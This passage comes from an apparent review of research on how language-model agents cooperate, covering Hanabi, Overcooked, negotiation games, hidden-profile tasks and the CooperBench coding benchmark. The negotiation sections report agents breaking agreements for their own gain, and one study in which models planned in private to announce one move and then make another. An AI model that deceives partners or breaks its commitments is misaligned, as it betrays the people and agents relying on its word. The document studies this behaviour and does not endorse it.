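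The same step helped in one of the two chase games. In that game, two players repair generators while a killer hunts them, and one may have to lure the killer away from the other. GPT-4-turbo escaped in 83% of games with the step and 50% without it. In the other game, two players corner a thief in a maze where they can see everyone's position. GPT-4-turbo succeeded every time, with or without the step.

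These results rest on very few games. The Hanabi averages appear to come from three games each, and the difference in the escape game from six games per version. Agashe and colleagues also report that models that better answered the questions about partners scored higher in Hanabi, but this correlation covers just four models. GPT-4-turbo was the best of them at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities would seem correlated across the four.

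### Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen, so a cook can often do well by doing whichever task comes next, such as bringing a third onion when the pot has two.

GPT-4-turbo did much better here than in Hanabi. Agashe and colleagues compared it with two kinds of program that had learned the game through long practice, and it had the highest average score in three of five kitchens. In a kitchen where the cooks must pass ingredients across a counter, it scored 180 points, compared with 169.5 for the better program. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where the cooks easily get in each other's way, it scored lower, 140 to 190.8.

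The contrast fits the idea that models struggle mainly when they have to work out what a partner knows, but the two games also differ in other ways. GPT-4-turbo had less to do in Overcooked. The prompt included how far away everything was and whether the partner was blocking the way, and separate software turned an instruction such as "pick up an onion" into individual steps. A mistake in Overcooked usually wastes a little time, while three mistakes end a game of Hanabi.

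### Seventeen models and three prompts

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test. Each of 17 models played the same ten deals with two, three, four and five players, always with copies of itself, for a total of 40 games per prompt. The researchers named their three prompts after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- Watson describes the table, the other players' hands and what hints have directly told each player about their own cards.
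- Sherlock adds a list, worked out by the game software, of what every card could still be from its holder's point of view. It also gives strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
- Mycroft leaves out the list, and the model has to keep its own notes from turn to turn on what everyone knows. The researchers tested only some of the best reasoning models this way.

With the Watson prompt, seven of the eight reasoning models averaged more than 13 points, while the ordinary models generally scored below 10. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was in the higher group, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size, was in the lower one.

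The Sherlock prompt widened the gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones. It raised the reasoning models' scores in most settings, by 2.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.6 for o4-mini. The best models reached 15 to 18. It lowered the scores of all but one of the ordinary models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 4 points on average, apparently because the calculations confused it. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the answer format contributed in some cases, because models had to rate the possible moves before reasoning about them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt.

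Having Grok-3-mini, a reasoning model, propose five moves per turn and then choose among them helped only when the prompt was poor. With the Watson prompt, this added about 1.5 points in games with three to five players. With the Sherlock prompt, it added only 0.1 on average, because the model kept proposing nearly the same move.

When the models had to keep their own notes, they scored lower than with the Sherlock prompt: o3 by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini by 2.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini by about 3.7 each. The researchers then had o4-mini rate the accuracy of some of its own notes and Grok-3-mini's from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the true state of the game. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's scored 0.25. Some apparent failures to understand partners are therefore due to poor record-keeping, though the two are hard to separate in Hanabi because most of the record is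 about who knows what.

The best models still trailed good human players when the software kept the records for them, so record-keeping can't be the whole problem. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced players at about 18 to 23 points, based on 80,699 games logged on the website BoardGameGeek, and the best models at roughly the 25th percentile. The comparison probably favors the models, since people at a table have to remember the hints themselves. But players may not log some of their bad games, which would inflate the human scores.

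Some mistakes had nothing to do with other players. With the green stack at 2, one model played a green 5 and said this would raise the score by three. GPT-4o often repeated hints it had already given. Some models, mostly ordinary ones, rated one move highest and then made another, apparently failing to act on their own judgment.

Models can also read too much into a partner's moves. Ramesh and colleagues had a team of specialised agents advise on each move. One agent guessed teammates' intentions from their past play. In two-player games, its guesses made the results erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few ending below 10, so the researchers removed it. By contrast, the partner-interpretation step that had helped GPT-4-turbo covered only the partner's latest action.

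All 17 models came out by mid-2025, so these scores probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The clash between GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that newer models can still have trouble with hints, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

### Reading hints and giving them

A hint can fail because the receiver misreads it or because the giver didn't foresee how the receiver would read it. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured these two kinds of failure separately in five-player games. With every hint, the giver wrote down its reason and how it expected the receiver to understand the hint, and the receiver wrote down what it thought the giver meant. Another language model then scored how well these statements matched. The table shows four of the 14 models, with game scores converted to Hanabi's usual 25-point scale.

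| Model | Reading a partner's hint (out of 100) | Foreseeing how a partner will read one (out of 100) | Game score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87 | 68 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 72 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 61 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 70 | 1.8 |

All 14 models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how a partner would interpret them. This is consistent with second-order reasoning being harder, but the prediction score also depends on the partner. If Alice gives a clear hint and Bob misreads it, her reasonable prediction is counted as wrong.

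Skill at reading hints had a correlation of 0.76 with the game score, compared with 0.58 for skill at foreseeing how others would read them. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reading hints. The evidence for this is weak, because better models tend to be better at both skills and at the rest of the game. Llama 3.3 also read hints as well as Qwen3-8B and was better at foreseeing how others would read them, but scored less than a third as many points. Something other than understanding the hints must have held it back, and the statements don't show what. Like the models that knew Mary was unaware of the mouldy chips, Llama 3.3 could often say what another player was thinking without doing well at the task that depended on it.

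### Playing with an unfamiliar partner

Copies of one program can develop habits that don't work with other partners. In tests by Agashe and colleagues, the Simplified Action Decoder, a specialised Hanabi program, averaged 23.7 points with a copy of itself but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two versions of another program, Off-Belief Learning. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two versions.

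Agashe and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to new partners, and their scores do drop less than the Simplified Action Decoder's did. But Off-Belief Learning averages about 24 with copies of itself, so a team that included it should arguably have scored clearly higher than two copies of GPT-4-turbo, and it didn't. Off-Belief Learning was also an easy partner to play with, since its designers trained it to give hints that make sense without private conventions. Each average again comes from three games.

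In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo played with programs that imitate human players. In nearly every kitchen, it outscored the older programs trained on human play. It roughly matched a newer program designed for unfamiliar partners, except in one kitchen, where the newer program was well ahead. These results come from a single game from each starting position.

Mixed teams of language models also seem to work reasonably well. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams fell in between, about 1.7 points above the o4-mini teams. If the models had relied on incompatible habits, the mixed teams would probably have done worse than both kinds of single-model team. But they tested only one pair of models, and the mixed teams may have done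 well because these models have few conventions that could conflict.

Human-like partners with strong conventions are a harder test. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) trained such partners on more than 147,000 games from the website hanab.live, whose players share an elaborate set of conventions for giving and reading hints. People averaged about 23 points in a sample of those games. With one of the trained partners, DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 5.4 points, or 9.9 when the prompt described the conventions. Off-Belief Learning scored 21.0 without training on any human games.

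Dizdarević and colleagues score a game as 0 if the team loses all three lives. R1's median score was 0 with or without the conventions, so at least half of its games ended that way in both conditions. With the conventions, its overall average was 9.9, so the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more. R1 could therefore cooperate well with a human-like partner for an entire game, but not reliably.

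In three-player games, R1 averaged about 14.5 points, more than any other method the researchers tried under the same conditions, though they had no three-player version of Off-Belief Learning. Describing the conventions made almost no difference in these games. R1 played only 100 games, while each of the other methods played 1,000, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### One model, very different scores

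*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of planning tasks and games that includes Hanabi, also tested DeepSeek-R1. The model's results there are hard to reconcile with those of other researchers, and even with each other.

| Researchers | Players | R1's partners | R1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 2 | Copies | 6.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 3 | Copies | 16.0 |
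| Yao and colleagues | 4 | Copies | 11.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 | Copies | 13.0 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, Watson prompt | 2 | Copies | 14.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | 5 | Copies | 7.5 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | 2 | Human-like program | 5.4 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, with conventions | 2 | Human-like program | 9.9 |

Judging by the first row alone, R1 can hardly play with a partner, but the fifth row places it among the better models. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to an unstable procedure and point out that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games each model played. R1's four averages in SPIN-Bench are all consistent with only three games each, and a few early losses would be enough to produce a score of 6.

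The scoring rule can't account for the difference, because both groups gave a team that lost all its lives the points it had at that moment. The prompt probably can't either. When Ramesh and colleagues tried different prompts on Grok-3-mini in five-player games, it averaged 14.5 points with the SPIN-Bench prompt and 12.2 with their own minimal prompt. It is less clear why R1 did so badly in Liang and colleagues' games. Having to write out its intentions and predictions with every hint may have distracted it from the game.

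The scoring rule matters when comparing either group's results with those of Dizdarević and colleagues. A team that has placed 17 cards and then loses its last life gets 17 points under one rule and 0 under the other, so a model that knows the rule should take more risks under the first rule. Agashe and colleagues told their models that losing all three lives would score 0 but still counted the cards placed, so GPT-4-turbo could average 4.3 points while losing all its lives in every game.

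Comparing models tested under the same procedure is safer than comparing results across studies. In SPIN-Bench, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest with every number of players except three. It averaged 16.4 points with two players and 14.2 with five, while GPT-4o averaged 6.6 and 4.6. Reasoning models also did better than most non-reasoning models in the games run by Liang and colleagues, although GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, came second of 14. The advantage of reasoning models is therefore fairly well established, but their absolute scores remain uncertain.

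### Training a small model on Hanabi

If models cooperate badly because their training data contain too little joint work, training them on more of it should help. Ramesh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it averaged 4.8 points with the Sherlock prompt.

The model was first trained to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini. It learned some basic habits, such as hinting at 1s early and then playing them, but its average score rose by only about one point. With four or five players, it sometimes played overconfidently and lost its lives early.

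Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns to favour those that earn a reward, worked much better. The researchers used about 6,000 examples from o3's games, in which another language model had rated the possible moves. For each position, Qwen3-4B produced 16 answers and received a larger reward for choosing a highly rated move. Its average score rose to 12.3 with the Sherlock prompt, about 4 points above GPT-4.1, the best of the ordinary models. With the Mycroft prompt, it rose from 1.7 to 8.3. Both scores were about 3 points below those of o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on new deals to rule out memorisation, but used only five for each number of players.

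The training also helped in a different cooperative game. Ten copies of the model each propose a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players don't know how many others are playing, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The trained model won 73% of 200 games, up from 61% before training, and a second run of 200 games gave almost the same result.

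The model also improved on some tasks that involve no partner. Its accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%, with a smaller gain for shorter texts. It became slightly better at following instructions. The share of competition mathematics problems it could solve within ten attempts stayed at 73.3%.

These results suggest that the right training data can make up for much of the weakness, since a very small model came close to much larger ones. They are less convincing evidence that the small model learned to cooperate in general. In the number game, players can't see each other's guesses, so a team can improve by making steadier adjustments without any player understanding the others. A model might do that just because it has become better at keeping track of events and following instructions.

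Qwen3-4B also didn't practise with partners during training. It learned from ratings of individual moves in other models' games, and in the Hanabi tests it played only with copies of itself. A convention it picked up from o3's games would work well in such a team, because every player would share it, but it could fail with a partner that interprets hints differently, as GPT 5.2's convention did with Gemini 3 Pro.

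## Negotiating a shared plan over limited resources

Unlike Hanabi players, agents in a negotiation can say whatever they like and may want different results. They have to agree on a plan and then keep to it. Pairs of language models do far better in negotiation games when they can talk, and most pairs find the best possible plan at least once in four rounds. But they also settle for poor plans, and some break an agreement moments after making it.

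### Private projects and a common supply

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao and colleagues had two agents buy materials from a shared supply. Each agent has three private projects, which need different materials and earn different numbers of points. In every round, each agent can send the other up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined demand for any material exceeds the supply, both get nothing. After each of the game's four rounds, each agent sees what the other bought but not how many points it earned.

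The supply in each round is 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, at $1, $1.50 and $3 a unit (the names of the materials vary). Each agent can spend $18 on at most two materials, and unspent money is worth nothing. In one scenario, the agents have the following projects, which they can repeat as often as their materials allow:

- Wood agent: 5 wood and 1 stone for 9 points, 6 stone for 3 points, or 5 gold for 1 point
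- Stone agent: 5 stone and 1 wood for 9 points, 4 wood and 1 gold for 7 points, or 6 wood and 3 stone for 4 points

If either agent had the whole supply, it could run its best project twice and earn 18 points. They can't both do this, because they would need 12 wood and 12 stone. The table shows some of the possible outcomes.

| Wood agent buys | Stone agent buys | Wood agent earns | Stone agent earns | Total |
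|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wood, 2 stone | 2 wood, 10 stone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 wood, 1 stone | 1 wood, 5 stone | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 wood, 7 stone | 4 wood, 1 gold | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 gold | 2 wood, 10 stone | 1 | 18 | 19 |

Yao and colleagues measure how far the agents' interests conflict with a compatibility ratio:

$$\text{compatibility ratio} = \frac{M}{V_1 + V_2}$$

Here $M$ is the highest total the two agents can earn together, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the most each could earn with the whole supply. If each could earn 50 points alone and the best joint total is 80, the ratio is 0.8. In the wood and stone scenario it is 19/36, or about 0.53. The ratio is about 0.5 in the competitive scenarios, about 0.8 in the mixed ones, and about 1 in the fully compatible ones, where both agents can get their best result at once.

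The two measures are joint efficiency, which is the agents' total as a percentage of the best possible total, and the optimum rate, which is the percentage of rounds in which the agents reach that best total. The even split in the table has an efficiency of 95% but counts as a miss on the optimum rate.

The even split may not be a mistake, because the researchers told each agent to maximise its own points over the whole game. The wood agent has no reason to accept 1 point so that its partner can earn 18, unless they take turns. Agents rarely took turns. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed between rounds only 16.3% of the time. A pair in a competitive scenario can therefore miss the best joint total because an agent is sensibly maximising its own points. In a fully compatible scenario, missing that total means that at least one agent earns less and neither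 earns more.

### How often the pairs succeeded

The experiment had 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model played with a copy of itself and with both of the others. The table gives the results for the competitive and the fully compatible scenarios.

| Pair | Competitive: efficiency | Competitive: optimum rate | Competitive: demand above supply | Compatible: efficiency | Compatible: optimum rate |
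|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 38.4% | 22.7% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 32.5% | 38.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 34.4% | 10.6% | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 87.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 21.9% | 29.4% | 85.1% | 52.5% |

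Across all the scenarios, 81.7% of games included at least one round with the best possible total. Where the partners stayed together, the first such round came after 1.6 rounds on average. Pairs also learned from their worst mistake, which was demanding more than was available. This happened in 15.7% of rounds, but the pair earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed and almost never repeated exactly the same demands.

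The compatible scenarios are the fairest test of planning together, since neither agent has to give anything up. In these scenarios, pairs of GPT-5 mini and pairs of Sonnet 4.5 lost less than 10% of the possible points, while pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash lost about a quarter.

In the competitive scenarios, pairs of different models often did better than two copies of the same model. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8% efficiency, well above what either model reached with a copy of itself. But no mixed pair reached the best total more often than two copies of GPT-5 mini did. The mixed pairs gained mainly by wasting fewer rounds on demands that exceeded the supply. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when goals conflict. Two copies may, for example, tend to hold out for the same material at once.

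### What the controls rule out

As a first control, every model had to solve every scenario alone, but only once. In the game, the models had no instruction to look for the best joint total.

In another control, same-model pairs submitted their purchases without talking. Their efficiency in competitive games was 18.0%, compared with 63.2% when they could talk. Talking helped even in compatible games, raising efficiency from 56.8% to 87.2%. Compatible games often have several best plans, and if the agents pick different ones, their purchases can still exceed the supply.

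The researchers then ran 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in which both agents saw all the projects before they started talking, so they didn't need to exchange information.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Optimum rate | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with demand above supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with an even split that missed the best total | 5.0% | 1.7% |
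| Repeats of an allocation that could have been improved | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with conflicting ideas of the situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with a broken commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Full information almost eliminated misunderstandings and brought the pairs closer to the best total, but they didn't reach it any more often. They repeated mediocre allocations twice as often as without it and broke about as many commitments. Yao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is forming a plan together, committing to it and carrying it out.

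This result comes from a single pair of models. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 did worse together in competitive games, although the paper describes the tested pair as the weakest mixed pair, so the test may be less demanding than that description implies. In 12 further games where each agent could also see how the other earned its reward, the optimum rate was 64.6%, so the agents may still have lacked some useful information.

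Results differed on a cooperative task in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, where three agents divide ten tasks among themselves for a shared reward. Groups of GPT-5.1 earned 80.3% of the maximum when each agent knew only some of the facts, and 95.5% when every agent knew all of them. A single agent that knew all the facts and decided without discussion earned 91.7%. For GPT-5.1, most of the shortfall from the maximum therefore came from missing information, and discussion did not lower the reward.

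A difference between the two games could explain this. In the task-sharing game, nobody can gain at a partner's expense, and a leader makes the final decision for everyone, so the others take no separate action that could break the agreement. In Yao and colleagues' game, each agent has to carry out its own half of the plan.

*When Plans Collide*, the companion paper, traces the failures to its three stages of joint planning. Agents share too little information to form a good plan, settle on poorly informed early proposals, and abandon agreed plans when it is time to act. Other experiments have examined each failure more closely.

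### Getting the facts from each other

Agents in Yao and colleagues' game volunteered concrete details of their projects in just over half of the rounds. In a small test with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 in competitive games, the optimum rate rose from 20.7% to 28.8% when the researchers told the agents to start by sharing these details, and fell to 16.3% when they told the agents to reason about the other side's goals instead. With only 20 games for each instruction, either change could be due to chance.

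Psychologists use a standard test called a hidden profile to see whether groups pool what their members know. The facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, and only the facts held by individual members point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such problems for groups of models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

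In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate to. They all know that West City (across a bridge) and East Town (through a tunnel) have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

- the river is just below the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
- a fire is blocking the truck

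Together, these facts make the bridge and the tunnel bad choices. North Hill is the right answer because people can still reach it by the driveway. The researchers don't tell the agents that each has different information.

Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts solved 80.7% of the problems, while groups that had to pool the facts solved 30.1%. The best group result was 67.1%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models didn't reliably form better groups, and larger groups did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven.

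People also find this hard. On three of the problems, human groups got 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents got 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts. Splitting up the information lowered the models' accuracy more, but much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of earlier experiments that found human groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member had.

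Li and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 of the problems, groups of GPT-4.1 agents got 3.7% right after an ordinary discussion. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. The agents could evidently combine the facts once someone had stated them.

A gentler change also raised GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 80.0%, without telling the agents that their information differed. The researchers had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then had the agents weigh the evidence before voting. Hints helped in much the same way in SimpleToM, but the original failure here is weaker evidence that models can't understand what others know, because the agents had no particular reason to suspect that the others knew anything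 different. Still, when the researchers told GPT-4.1 that the agents' information differed, on a smaller set of three problems, accuracy reached only 36.7%.

### Settling on a plan

Agents that exchange information may still agree too soon. In Yao and colleagues' games with unchanging projects, pairs had 339 chances to improve on a round that had earned points but missed the best total, and they repeated exactly the same allocation 29.2% of the time. The researchers call this stubborn anchoring. It was more common when partners stayed together (40.7%) than when one agent's memory was wiped after each round (15.9%).

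A shared history can still help a pair. Wiping the memory lowered the optimum rate by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better without it. Models may get less out of a shared history than people do. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs who repeatedly described things to each other. People gradually shortened their descriptions and developed wording specific to their partner, while models put in the same effort with or without a shared history.

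Some agents also accepted their partner's first proposal. Proposals such as "you take 4 stone" usually came in the opening message, before any agent had explained its projects. In the first round of games where projects stayed the same, agents followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. Agents asked for equal amounts of a material in 12.5% of rounds, but about half of those rounds still reached the best total.

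A model could accept a poor plan because it doesn't know what its partner wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tests this with a buyer and a seller who negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each has its own private weights for these terms. Some agents also receive a ranked list of the other side's priorities, which should help them give way on terms they care little about and demand something valuable in return.

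The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each condition with Qwen3-235B and found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a score of 0 means the deal is no better for an agent than walking away, and 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
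| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer barely benefited from knowing the seller's priorities. When the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse, though the seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance.

The models had understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had said in their private reasoning about the seller's priorities was correct. To see what they did with this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers each time an agent changed its offer:

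$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\ d_f\,\Delta_f) \qquad\qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The first, $c$, measures how far the new offer moves towards what the agent thinks the other side wants. For each term $f$ that the agent mentions, $d_f$ is 1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of that term and −1 if less, and $\Delta_f$ is the change in the offer on that term. The second, $g$, measures how far the offer moves towards what the agent itself wants on its $K$ most important terms, where $\theta_k$ is the weight the agent gives to term $k$.

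A seller who throws in free accessories and asks for a higher price in return can make both $c$ and $g$ positive. In practice, when $c$ was positive, $g$ was usually close to zero or negative, because the agents gave the other side what it wanted and got little back. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Sellers conceded far more than buyers did, although the same model played both roles. This suggests the model may have been at least partly imitating an obliging salesperson, so the results may understate how well it can bargain. When both sides had the information, they did come closer to a deal that neither could improve without hurting the other.

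Cosentino and colleagues also made agents name a concession and a demand before every offer, but this brought the deals no closer to the best available ones. An agent can name a trade in one step, but to negotiate well it also has to plan for the other side's responses over several turns.

Agents can also fail to act on what they know about a partner's character. In Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiate a series of projects, and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail. A deal needs four of the five votes. The agents carry only one thing from one negotiation to the next, a score for how much they trust each of the others. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't reliably produce more agreements. Telling the agents how to use the scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage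 points.

A high agreement rate can overstate how well a model negotiates, though. In the same experiment, before any trust scores were added, GPT-5.4 mini reached an agreement in 99.5% of games with reasoning switched off, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepts less than its own minimum, was 67.8%. With reasoning switched on, the invalid rate fell to 14.7%, while the agreement rate stayed above 95%. More reasoning evidently helps an agent check whether a deal is acceptable.

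### Keeping to an agreement

In Yao and colleagues' game, even a good plan fails if one agent then buys something else. A language model labelled the transcripts and marked a broken commitment in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of those where demand exceeded supply. Its labels matched human ones reasonably well in a check of 40 rounds. But it was told to count tentative statements such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as commitments, so agents probably broke firm agreements less often than that.

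In one game with the wood and stone projects described above, the wood agent broke an agreement. It had proposed to take 8 wood and 2 stone and leave the rest. GPT-5 mini, playing the stone agent, accepted, so each stood to earn 9 points. The wood agent then bought 10 wood. Total demand for wood came to 12, and both got nothing.

Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia, because the wood agent worked out its purchase from scratch and didn't refer to the agreement in its private reasoning. But the agent did write there that its partner would take about 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", and that the larger purchase was excellent "if supply allows it". So it remembered part of the conversation. It may have forgotten the partner's 2 wood or taken a chance on the supply.

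In another game, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take 6 stone and some gold, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed to take the other 4 stone. After Sonnet submitted its purchase, Qwen noticed that 9 stone would earn it 27 points. It announced that it would take all 10 and told Sonnet to use "the remaining stone". There was none left, and again both got nothing. Qwen was pursuing its own reward, but its reasoning shows that it also thought Sonnet could still get stone. Even a purely selfish agent would have stuck to the agreement if it had kept track of the supply.

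Khatua and colleagues also found broken commitments between coding agents, but neither study was designed to distinguish lapses from deliberate breaches. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction by asking each agent for a private plan before it announced its move. If the agent planned to announce one thing and do another, and then did so, the breach was premeditated, at least by the agent's own account. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each.

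How often models broke their promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, but it did so 61.9% of the time in one where a single volunteer has to accept a lower reward for the group's benefit. Across all models and games, the rate ranged from 0% to 98.6%. Where the rate was highest, models had planned more than 90% of their broken promises in advance, except for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, which had planned only 4.5%.

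Agents sometimes break their announcements in ways that help the group. In one game, diners split the bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 broke its word about as often, but did so by ordering the expensive dish. The set-up may also have encouraged deception, since asking an agent separately for its intended move and its planned announcement suggests that the two could differ.

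Shi and colleagues found that some models treat an announcement as binding and others do not. In mixed groups, this difference produced winners and losers from the first round to the last. Yao and colleagues' mixed pairs looked more successful by joint efficiency, but that measures only the total, so it wouldn't show if one agent regularly did better at the other's expense.

### Comparisons with people and stronger models

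Yao and colleagues did not test human pairs, so it isn't clear how many of these failures people would avoid in the same game. They also did not test flagship models. In a smaller set of games, two copies of the stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus had an optimum rate of 79.2% in compatible scenarios, compared with 43.8% for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The format of a negotiation can also make a capable model look incompetent. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 closed only 4% of deals when it had to track the time on its own, and 32% when it received regular reminders of the time left. When the negotiations were limited by turns instead of time, the models tested closed at least 95% of deals.

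*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) compared models with business-school students in a negotiation over a job offer. As in the car sale, both sides can gain by trading terms they value differently. The 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the highest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, reliably more than the students, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%, reliably less.

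Zhu and colleagues also gave the models an extra step for tracking the other side's preferences and planning the next move. With this step, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3% and no model did reliably worse than the students. GPT-5 hardly changed. The weaker results therefore seem to come partly from models not tracking the other side's preferences unless prompted, although the extra planning could account for some of the gain.

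GPT-5 was also competitive when it negotiated directly against students. It took 60.3% of the gains when haggling over the price of a property. In a second job negotiation, for which the students had just been specially coached, the students took 53.8% of the gains, a lead too small to rule out chance.

These results make it hard to argue that language models in general can't find a good joint plan by talking. They give less evidence about whether models keep to a plan, because the score in *PieArena* depends directly on the terms both sides accept. Neither side has to carry out its part afterwards, which is where the wood agent went wrong.

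## Two coding agents working on the same software

Two agents that each write part of the same program have no reason to bargain, since neither gains from the other's loss. Even so, pairs of leading 2025 models succeeded only a little over half as often as a single agent doing both jobs, and a newer model showed the same weakness in late 2026. Most of this gap disappears when the agents take turns, or when each knows the other's assignment.

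### How CooperBench works

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same library. Eight of the researchers wrote the features and their tests, starting from real changes by programmers. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines in one or two files. They are grouped into pools, and every pair in a pool makes a task, so a pool of six features gives 15 tasks.

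The two features are always compatible. For each pool, the researchers wrote one version of the code that contains every feature and passes every test. But the features often affect the same lines. In 77.3% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

Each agent works on its own copy of the code and sees only the description of its own feature. It can't open its partner's copy, but it can send a message at any time, which the partner receives at its next step. After at most 100 actions per agent, software merges the two copies. If both agents have changed the same lines, ordinary merging software can't combine the changes and reports a merge conflict. The researchers then try keeping both versions, and if that fails too, they use a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

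### One failed pair

Jinja is a Python library that fills in templates, such as web pages. One of its functions, groupby, sorts a list into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option called case_sensitive, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" go in separate groups. Its default had to be False, which treats them as the same, as the library's sort function does by default. Agent 2 had to add an option called reverse, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same short list at the top of the function, so independent edits would conflict.

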